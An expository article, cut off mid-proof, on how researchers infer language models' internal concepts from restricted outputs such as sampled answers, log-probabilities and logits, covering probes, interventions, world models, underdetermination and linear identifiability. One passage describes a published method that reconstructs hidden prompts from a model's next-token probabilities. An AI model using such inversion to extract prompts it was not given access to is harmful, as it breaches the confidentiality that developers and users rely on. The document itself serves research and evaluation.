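# Inferring the internal concepts of language models from restricted outputs

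## What a language model computes and what an observer sees

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The model performs billions of arithmetic steps to produce each answer, but a user sees only the resulting words, and researchers outside the company that built the model often see little more. Many of these researchers want to know what the model represents while it computes an answer, for example whether it tracks the pieces on a chessboard or holds something like a map of Europe. They try to infer this from a restricted output, which is the limited part of the model's behaviour that an observer can see, such as one word, a forced choice, a legal move or a few probabilities.

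### From a prompt to a word

When a user asks a language model "Is Oslo farther north than Rome? Answer yes or no.", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates the vector at each position, partly with information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, and in large models it contains thousands of numbers.

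The last hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the model's scores for the next token. The model stores another vector, the unembedding, for each token in the vocabulary and takes its dot product with the hidden state to get the token's score, or logit. If h is the hidden state and uᵢ is the unembedding of token i, the logit is zᵢ = uᵢ · h. For a simple example with invented values, suppose that h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has four tokens.

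| Token | Unembedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.83 |
| No | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.11 |
| It | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.04 |
| Oslo | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.02 |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probability of "Yes" is 148.4 divided by 178.6, or about five in six. The whole column of probabilities is the next-token distribution. A sampler draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers can often set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature makes the top token nearly certain, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal.

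### Levels of access

An observer who sees one sampled word learns very little about the distribution it came from. "Yes" could come from the distribution above, from one in which "No" was almost as likely, or from one in which "No" was more likely.

An observer can estimate the probability of "Yes" by asking the question repeatedly and taking the share of "Yes" among N independent answers. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/N), or about four percentage points for the 0.83 with a hundred answers. Sampling works less well for rare tokens. A hundred draws would miss "Oslo" entirely about one time in five, and a token with a one-in-a-million chance would take more draws than most budgets allow. Some uses need less precision. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether one model derives from another that requires only a rough ranking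 of the probabilities. With at most 16 samples per text, it still gave p-values below 0.001 on an open model with seven billion parameters. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) also treats repeated sampling as a fallback for closed models, less efficient than reading a probability in a single pass.

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, usually as logarithms ("log-probabilities"). An observer can then get these probabilities from one query instead of estimating them from thousands, even for tokens the sampler never picks. The probabilities of all other tokens stay hidden. *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, compares a model's token rankings before and after extra training to find out what the training changed. The method has difficulty when an interface shows only the top five tokens and the two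 lists barely overlap.

The full set of logits adds values for the rest of the vocabulary, including tokens that the model would almost never produce. It also adds one number that the softmax removes, the overall level of the logits. Logits of 15, 13, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 3, 2 and 1, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

Hidden states hold information that earlier layers computed and that the final step may have dropped. *What do your logits know?* (2026) compares levels of access in an experiment, starting with the hidden states at every layer and narrowing to the top logits, then to just the two logits for "yes" and "no".

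Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or hidden states. Some writers call the cases in between grey-box, but they disagree about what belongs there. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) counts a full vector of probabilities as black-box and raw logits as grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts log-probabilities as grey-box, together with limited access to hidden activations. It is therefore safer to ask which numbers an observer had than to rely on these labels.

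Commercial interfaces differ widely, and some have become more restrictive. One OpenAI programming interface, documented in *Create chat completion*, returns up to 20 log-probabilities per token position and up to 128 answers per request. It also lets developers add a chosen amount to any token's logit before sampling. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings whenever reasoning is on, meaning that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

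Google added log-probabilities to Gemini, then removed them from newer models. Dong (2025) announced them for Google's cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models no longer returned them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a reply described the change as intended for all 3.X models. The exchange does not establish whether Gemini 4 returns them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents a way to call Claude with OpenAI's software, lists requests for log-probabilities as ignored and allows one answer per request. For Anthropic's newest models, the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* adds that developers should leave out temperature, that reasoning is always on, and that nobody can write the first words of the model's answer. An observer of these models can therefore only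 collect repeated samples.

Other interfaces still show more. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented limit of five top tokens for Alibaba's Qwen interface and 20 for an interface that hosts the Chinese GLM models. The hosting company DeepInfra offers up to 20 for DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model privately and observe every level.

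If a model reasons before it answers, the share of "Yes" among a hundred sampled answers estimates how often the whole process of reasoning and answering ends in "Yes". This can differ from the probability of "Yes" immediately after the question, because each answer depends on the reasoning sampled before it.

### Present, used, and shared with people

An internal concept is a distinction that a model's hidden states carry and that its computation can use, whether or not people have a name for it. It takes separate evidence to show that the hidden states contain some information, that the model uses it, and that it matches a human concept, but discussions of internal concepts often conflate these claims.

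Researchers use probes to test whether information is present in a model. A probe is a small predictor trained to read some property from hidden states or output scores. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of an English–French translation model carries the language of the input. The researcher collects hidden states for many sentences, labels each sentence English or French, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that, for a hidden state h, w · h + b is positive for one language and negative for the other. If the probe's error is low enough, the hidden states carry the information in a form that the probe can extract.

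A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In the toy example, suppose that the second number in h is high for questions in English and low for questions in French. A probe could then identify the language every time. But the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" is (1, 0) · h, which is just the first number, so the second number doesn't affect the choice between the two words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, warn that this can easily happen in practice because, with thousands of numbers to combine, some linear formula will pick out some fact about the world that later layers never use. A 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, cited in *Before the Choice* (2026), found high probe accuracy for properties that a model did not need for its task. As a partial check, Li and colleagues suggest training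 the same kind of probe on the output of a random function. If the probe does just as well there, its accuracy can't be attributed to the network.

Evidence that a model uses information in a hidden state comes from an intervention, which means deliberately changing the state and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Lowering the first number in h from 2 to −1 makes "No" more likely than "Yes". Changing the second number doesn't affect the odds between "Yes" and "No", but it does change the odds of an answer that begins with "It". Whether the model uses a number therefore depends on which output is being considered.

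*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) collects standards for interventions. A good intervention alters one factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and tests a prediction about the direction of the change. One variant deletes information instead of altering it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly found the directions from which a probe could read a property and projected them out of the hidden states, then measured how the model's behaviour changed. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions, since any damage to a hidden state may change the output.

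Showing that an internal concept matches a human one requires further evidence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a direction in the hidden states of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic researchers linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. This would also fit a concept of bridges in general, or of famous landmarks, so the researchers checked that the strongest activations occurred only for this bridge. When they then forced the activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Some philosophers set further conditions for calling something a concept, in particular a standard by which it can be applied wrongly. An internal concept as defined above only has to be present and usable, and a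 model may well have many that no human language names.

### Rich and poor internal models

A language model's concepts can be part of a larger internal model of a domain. The world state is the facts about the domain that determine what can happen next, such as the position of every piece on a board. A rich internal model tracks the world state, and the language model reuses it across tasks. With a poor internal model, the language model gets the tested cases right by relying on memorised examples, separate rules of thumb or partial states.

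Two systems with different internals can give the same distances between 100 cities. One stores a distance for every pair, which takes 4,950 entries. The other stores a map with two coordinates per city, 200 numbers in all, and computes each distance on request. Adding a city requires 100 new entries in the first system but only two new numbers in the second. If a researcher shifts Oslo's coordinates south on the map, all 99 of its distances change together, and if the shift is large enough, so does the answer to whether Oslo is north of Rome. In the table of pairs, editing one entry changes only one distance, and answering whether one city is north of another requires a separate table.

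Li and colleagues give the idea a formal shape. Call the world W; some process of observation α turns it into input text. The first part of the network, f₁, computes hidden states from the text, and the second part, f₂, computes the output. The hidden states contain a world model M, here the map, if a simple readout g recovers from them what a simple modelling function φ would take directly from the world:

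φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

Both functions have to be simple, for instance linear. Otherwise the readout itself could compute the concept, and we would learn little about the network from its success.

They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple readout works on the raw input. It counts as emergent only if no such readout works on the output, because otherwise the task required the information. It is causal if the state of M determines some aspect of what the network produces. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

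The condition on learning matters for geography. Researchers have found that hidden states of language models contain approximate coordinates of real places. This does not by itself show that the network built a map, because, as Li and colleagues point out, simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear one.

This definition is based on a model's internals and deliberately excludes accuracy. A lookup table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe board correctly, but Li and colleagues see no use in calling it a model of the game. Other researchers define world models by behaviour, and some of the disagreement over whether language models have them is about which definition to use. Li and colleagues also don't require a world model to be reusable across tasks. They allow for local world models that work in only one domain, and suspect that researchers will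 find only this kind in general-purpose systems.

Rich and poor are best treated as the ends of a scale, with most networks somewhere between. A network trained on moves from the board game Othello represents the state of the board in its hidden states, but closer study found that it also uses brittle rules of thumb to predict moves. A language model could likewise have a decent map of Europe but only memorised distances for everywhere else.

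### Why infer from outputs at all

The most obvious reason observers see only restricted outputs is that companies keep the weights of the leading commercial models secret. Companies also have reason to withhold even the logits, since Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use detailed output scores to work out facts about a model's architecture.

A model is hard to interpret even when its weights are open. Beckmann and Queloz call the study of model internals "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has many intriguing results but little agreement on concepts or methods. Probes and circuit analyses also have limits, so behavioural evidence remains useful even to someone with full access to the model.

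Outside evaluators who audit a model for dangerous capabilities can often only send queries and examine the answers, and they seldom have much time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to get more access, because sampling alone limits how confident anyone can be in the results. But they suggest white-box access mainly for models that mark a step-change in capability, and consider queries and outputs adequate for minor updates and low-risk releases.

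## Why the same outputs fit different internal models

A language model's collected outputs are compatible with more than one account of its internals, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. There are two reasons for this. First, an observer collects outputs for only some prompts, and these don't determine the model's input-output function, the rule that assigns a next-token distribution to every possible prompt. Second, even the complete function would not determine the mechanism, because different computations can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. More testing helps narrow down the function, but to learn about the mechanism, an observer also needs access to the internals or assumptions about which mechanisms are likely.

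### A walker on five positions

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes networks that learned to predict the moves of an agent walking along a line. When the line had five positions, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time. This is weak evidence that the networks kept track of the agent's position. If the possible moves are left, stay and right, and the agent can't step off either end, then staying is always legal, so a network could score 100% by predicting "stay" every time.

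| Position | Legal next moves | Two moves right | Three moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | legal | legal |
| 2 | left, stay, right | legal | legal |
| 3 | left, stay, right | legal | illegal |
| 4 | left, stay, right | illegal | illegal |
| 5 | left, stay | illegal | illegal |

An observer who sees which single moves are legal next can identify either end of the five positions, but cannot tell the middle three (2, 3 and 4) apart. An observer who sees only the model's top move learns even less. Staying is legal in every position, so a program that always answers "stay" would also score 100% without tracking anything.

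An observer can distinguish more positions by checking sequences of moves. On a line of five positions, three moves right are legal from position 2 but not from position 3, and two moves right are legal from 3 but not from 4. On a line of n positions, checking every sequence of up to k moves identifies any position less than k steps from an end, but the n − 2k positions in between cannot be told apart. With five positions, two-move sequences identify every position. With 101 positions, ten-move sequences leave 81 indistinguishable, and separating them all takes sequences of 50 moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem makes this link between states and their possible continuations exact.

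An observer can also go wrong by testing too few histories. Suppose the walker starts at position 1 and the observer tries every sequence of up to three moves. The walker never gets past position 4, so a program in which the line continues forever to the right would give the same legal moves in every test as a program with the correct five positions. The two programs first differ after four moves right, when only the program with the endless line allows a fifth.

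However many tests the observer runs, somebody could write a program that passes all of them and fails the next. Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. In practice we dismiss most of these programs because they seem contrived. That is often reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what training tends to produce, which the outputs don't establish.

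Suppose the observer could test every sequence, however long. One program might store the walker's distance from the left end, while another might store the whole list of moves and retrace the walk from the beginning each time. Both would always give the right answer, so the observer could not tell which was running by testing legal moves.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its extreme with an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking them up. Block starts from the very large but finite set of strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.

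The machine stores all these conversations. When a person types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can respond sensibly to anything anyone types during the hour. But according to Block, it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

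Nobody could build such a machine, because even if the person had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, ten turns would require about 10³⁰ branches. The machine only has to be possible in principle, because Block is arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. If the machine has that capacity but is not intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

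Block considers the objection that any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replies that programmers could build a machine that learns and solves problems for itself, whereas a programmer thought of and stored any pun the lookup machine produces. Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answers with the example of a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns of the trick will stop crediting Jones with brilliant chess, without needing a new definition.

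Block also does not require an intelligent system to work as humans do, and accepts that Martians with quite different internal processes could be intelligent. Block claims only that some kinds of process, such as this lookup, are not enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply that rejects Block's argument, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

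Whether or not the machine is intelligent, it has a poor internal model because it stores every answer separately, like the table of distances between cities.

A real language model cannot be a table of this kind, since even a trillion weights are far too few to store 10³⁰ replies. It could still rely heavily on memorised text, and *Representation in large language models* cites two experiments that test this. In one, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on Othello games that left out a quarter of the game tree. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99% for a network trained without this gap.

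Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a language model 60 pairs of numerical colour codes and names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when the pairs were random. A table of memorised pairs could not explain this result, but many other mechanisms could.

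### Same outputs, different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and computes its colour. The picture therefore contains each network's output for every input, a complete record that nobody can collect for a language model.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. An algorithm then varied the networks that had drawn those images. For comparison, the researchers took a network with the same layers but random weights and trained it to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The copy looks effectively identical to the original.

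The researchers could also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The copy's neurons showed a patchwork of patterns that didn't become symmetric until the output layer. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network often had an orderly effect, such as opening the mouth or making the skull wink. In the copy, the same kind of change distorted the output image.

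Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what could be a single regularity, here the symmetry of the skull, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The researchers still found this disorder when they examined other combinations of neurons and when they changed the weights in random directions. These results are evidence against the objection that the copy also represents symmetry, but in combinations of neurons they didn't plot.

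Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising, inventing things and learning. The evidence for this is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms for the two questions, but a single algorithm that animal words disrupt could make the same mistakes. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, but as they acknowledge, it may have learned one general method of adding or just learned to cover more cases separately.

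In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. Each network had six hidden units and learned to say whether the number of ones so far in a six-bit string was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then asked how many units it took to carry this odd-or-even information.

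To find out, the researchers had a network read two different three-bit beginnings, a base and a donor. They replaced the activity of some units in the base run with those units' activity in the donor run, then let the network read three more bits. If the final answer was right for the donor's beginning, those units had carried the information across. The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits and looked for the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

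These counts depend partly on the 90% threshold. A set that succeeds 89.9% of the time doesn't count and one that succeeds 90.1% does, although the networks may be almost the same. He et al. show that a network can cross such a threshold during training, going from four units to three, while its accuracy stays at 100%. The networks also match only in their answers, and may give those answers different probabilities. They clearly spread the information differently, but it would be wrong to picture them as three distinct algorithms.

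The researchers found similar differences in language models. They tested how many attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, carried the answer to a question. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each needed three.

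He and colleagues also constructed two systems that have exactly the same output probabilities two steps after every input. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units that all influence each other, and the other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before.

To describe how hard it is to tell such systems apart, the researchers define an information distance, D*. It measures how well one trial of the best available experiment separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false. Establishing the claim with an error probability of at most α takes, on average, at least this many trials:

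N = ln(1/α) / D*

If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, for example, the minimum is about 300 trials. An observer who can only set the input and read the output two steps later cannot distinguish these two systems with any number of trials, because D* between them is zero. An observer who can record one unit in the middle needs about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1.

The match holds only for outputs at that delay. In other settings, outputs can constrain a model's internals more tightly. Under certain conditions, a model's full output probabilities determine its representation up to a limited class of transformations.

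### "Gavagai"

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a related problem about human language, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when the thing is a rabbit and disagrees when it is an owl.

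The same answers would fit "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to support the translation "rabbit". But the words that the translator takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "yes" would fit the rabbit parts too. Philosophers still disagree about whether cleverer questions could solve the problem. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to develop such questions, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a translator could always adjust the dictionary to fit the answers.

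Quine went beyond underdetermination by arguing that facts about meaning can only be facts about observable behaviour. On his view, if behaviour doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to, there is nothing further to know. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, yet we don't deny that there are facts about trees and tables. Language models give us little reason to accept Quine's conclusion in full, because whether a model computes an answer from a stored position or from a list of past moves is a fact about the model, even if its outputs don't reveal it. But there may be no single right answer to which English word best describes a hidden state.

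Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave an empirical answer to Quine, arguing that the probabilities connecting a speaker's symbols are evidence about what those symbols mean. Suppose "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and another word, "snark", probably means "fur". If the speaker nearly always says "snark" when there is a gavagai, then "gavagai" is more likely to mean "rabbit". If the speaker almost never uses the two words together, it is more likely to mean "cooked meal".

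Suppose "snark" would accompany "gavagai" 90% of the time if "gavagai" meant "rabbit" and 10% of the time if it meant "cooked meal". Each time the words occur together, the odds in favour of "rabbit" increase ninefold, so three independent observations multiply them by 729. An observer can read similar conditional probabilities from a language model's next-token distributions.

The calculation depends on the assumption that "snark" means "fur". If that is also uncertain, the translator has to compare whole dictionaries, because changing one entry changes the evidence for the others. Armstrong accepts that the result will always be a matter of degree.

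Conditional probabilities don't help with the undetached rabbit parts. Armstrong thinks that if no situation the speaker would ever encounter could distinguish them from rabbits, we can treat the two meanings as the same. Similarly, someone who has only ever seen white rabbits might use "gavagai" to mean white rabbits, or to mean all rabbits while believing that all rabbits are white. Both lead to the same predictions in every situation so far.

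This rule is sensible if we only care about those situations, but asking the speaker about a brown rabbit could expose the difference. Even then, as Armstrong notes, we wouldn't know whether the answer reflected what the word had always meant or a decision to extend it. We have the same difficulty when we try an unusual prompt on a language model.

Further training can also expose differences between programs that give the same outputs. Suppose that one program for the five-position line counts steps, while another stores a separate answer for every sequence of up to ten moves. Both are then trained on one new example, which shows that a fifth move right is legal after four. The counting program can adapt by moving the end of the line, which changes its answers for every walk that reaches position 5. The other program can adapt by changing one entry. After this training, the programs disagree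 on some sequences of up to ten moves, although they previously agreed on all of them.

### A model of text or a model of the world

In 2020 Armstrong based a forecast about OpenAI's GPT series on a contrast between two internal models. A system that predicts human writing might contain a simplified model of how people produce text, or a full physical model of humanity and enough of the surrounding universe to work out what people would write. Armstrong thought the early GPT models had something like the simplified model, and that training would put no pressure on them to develop the physical one as long as the simplified one predicted text well. Armstrong therefore expected the series to level off at or near the best current human ability. As a test, Armstrong proposed giving a model all the physics papers up to 1904 to see whether it could come up with relativity.

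By late 2026, AI had passed the predicted ceiling, at least in mathematics, where it had solved famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But developers no longer trained models only to predict human text. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, such as a proof that passes a check. Armstrong had listed reinforcement learning among the pressures that could push a model towards a fuller model of the world. The forecast about the GPT series was wrong, but that doesn't show how far text prediction alone would have gone.

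Success in mathematics is weak evidence about which internal model a language model has, since a proof doesn't require a simulation of physics. There are also many possibilities between having no model of the world and simulating it physically. A language model that predicts text about rabbits may well benefit from representing some facts about rabbits, and it can do this without representing their atoms.

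### From one environment to another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its behaviour in another. Their basic assumptions make the observer's task easier. The agent has an internal model of causes and effects, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score under that model. In the original environment, the model correctly predicts the effects of every action. The observer knows the score and has as much data from that environment as needed.

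The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1, and the AI's score is the share of patients who do well. In the original data, 40% of patients are at level 1. Half of the level 1 patients do well with treatment A, and all of them do well with treatment B. Suppose everyone takes another drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

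The data cover only the 40% of patients who would have been at level 1 anyway, so they don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment at that level. Across all patients, treatment A could work for anywhere from 20% to 80%, and treatment B for anywhere from 40% to 100%. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the original data perfectly. In one, B works for 80% of patients and A for 20%. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%. The AI could have either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

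More relevant data could settle the choice. Let q be the share of patients who are naturally at level 1, and let a and b be the success rates of the two treatments among them. The observer can be sure that the AI will choose B if B's worst case is better than A's best case:

q · b > q · a + (1 − q)

With the success rates above, this holds when more than two thirds of patients are naturally at level 1. Data from several environments can also narrow the range. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will be different, and nobody knows what, the observer cannot rule out any choice.

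Even when the environment stays the same, an agent's behaviour cannot settle some questions about its internal model. Bellot and colleagues consider one definition of unfairness, under which a patient would have had a different expected outcome as a member of another group. Behaviour in the original environment never shows whether the agent's model implies such unfairness. They also consider harm, defined as making someone worse off than another action would have. Behaviour does limit how much harm the agent's model could attribute to its choices.

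### Performance and competence

Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour alone can support the claim that a system has representations. *Representation in large language models* argues that no behaviour is diagnostic of representation. Its example is Maha, who is driving home from work when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from there, so getting home with the children might suggest that she has a map, on paper or in her head, but she could also have tried every road or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. If she fails, she might still have a good map but have met a closed road.

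The example relies on Chomsky's distinction between performance, what a system does, and competence, the underlying knowledge that would explain it. A system can perform well by using tricks or perform badly despite being competent, which a shorter version of *Representation in large language models* calls "mutual underdetermination". So a language model's failure on one wording of a question doesn't show that it lacks the concept.

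*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) applies Block's argument to tests of GPT-4. Microsoft researchers had given the model tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed early signs of general intelligence. Grzankowski replies that when a child or a crow passes such a test, we also know something about its brain and its evolution, which makes mimicry an unlikely explanation. We lack this background for a language model, and we know it was trained on much of the internet. Grzankowski therefore wants researchers to study the internals of models, and thinks such work has already found better evidence of intelligence than the tests did.

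By contrast, Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a person, whatever its mechanism. Daniel Dennett similarly treats beliefs and goals as descriptions that are justified by how well they predict behaviour. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and describing it this way helps us predict what it will do as the climate changes.

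Much of the dispute is about what "representation" means. If representing something just means behaving in a certain pattern, enough behaviour can establish it. *Representation in large language models* requires an internal state that carries information and plays a causal role in what the system does. Under that requirement, behaviour is only evidence of representation, but it can be strong evidence if other explanations would make that behaviour unlikely.

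Behavioural tests can also rule out a tempting explanation. Grzankowski recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators tested Hans with and without blinders, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answer. Without examining his brain, they found that his success depended on the questioner knowing the answer, because he was reacting to people's unconscious cues.

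## What output probabilities fix mathematically

If two language models gave every token exactly the same probability after every text, then under a fairly mild condition their last hidden states would be the same except for a change of coordinates, however differently the models computed them. This follows from the simple form of a language model's final step, which also explains why an observer learns so little from a "yes" or a "no".

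### One number from "yes" and "no"

Write f(x) for the last hidden state after a text x, and g(y) for the unembedding of a token y. The softmax gives the token the probability

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where ∝ means "proportional to". The sum that the softmax divides by is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [p(yes|x) / p(no|x)] = f(x) · (g(yes) − g(no))

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Suppose the hidden state is f(x) = (2, 1, 0) and the unembeddings differ as follows.

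| Token | Unembedding minus that of "No" | Log-odds against "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Maybe | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Unclear | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |

An observer who sees only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" finds that "Yes" is about 20 times as likely. Even if the observer knows the unembeddings, they can infer from this only that the first two numbers of the hidden state add up to 3. The states (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 7) and (2, 1, −100) would all give the same odds, as would every other state on the same plane. Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of the sum but doesn't show where on the plane the hidden state lies.

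With all four tokens, the observer has three equations. If the hidden state is (a, b, c), then a + b = 3, b + c = 1 and a + c = 2, and the only solution is (2, 1, 0). An observer who doesn't know the unembeddings can't solve these equations, but still has the three log-odds (3, 1, 2). One fixed, invertible matrix turns every hidden state of this model into its log-odds, so the log-odds are the complete hidden state in different coordinates.

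The tokens' differences have to be linearly independent. If the fourth token were "Perhaps", with a difference of (1, 2, 1), its log-odds would always be the sum of those for "Yes" and "Maybe", so the observer would learn nothing new from it.

For each prompt, k visible tokens give k − 1 log-odds, which reveal at most k − 1 dimensions of the hidden state. The top 20 tokens, for example, reveal at most 19 dimensions of a state that may have thousands. An interface that returns true probabilities also shows the total probability of the remaining tokens, but this single number combines all their logits. A second prompt doesn't reveal the missing dimensions, because it produces a new hidden state.

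In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this count to reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities a model gave after it. For a model with D numbers in its hidden state, they needed only D + 1 log-probabilities per generated token instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. They estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo would require about 4,600 values instead of 100,277.

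The smaller set kept all the information the task needed. Using the probabilities at a single step, the system recovered 24% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 17% for an earlier system that used the whole vocabulary. With 64 steps, it recovered 51%. Adding 100 randomly chosen tokens to the set improved the results, probably because some tokens have nearly linearly dependent unembeddings.

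### The linear identifiability theorem

The same reasoning applies to whole models. A model is identifiable if its output distribution fixes its representation, up to a stated class of transformations. For language models, the basic result requires a diversity condition. If the hidden state has d numbers and y₀ is any token chosen as a reference, the hidden states for different texts must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences g(y) − g(y₀). The second requirement takes a vocabulary of more than d tokens, which is rarely a problem. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a hidden state of roughly a thousand numbers.

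Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, state the theorem as follows, building on earlier versions by Khemakhem and colleagues and by Roeder and colleagues. Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), with hidden states of the same size. If they give the same probability to every token after every text, and the first satisfies the diversity condition, then there is an invertible matrix A such that

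f(x) = A f′(x) for every text x

To prove this, pick d tokens whose differences from the reference token are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ hold the second model's differences for the same tokens. Since the two models agree on all log-odds,

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

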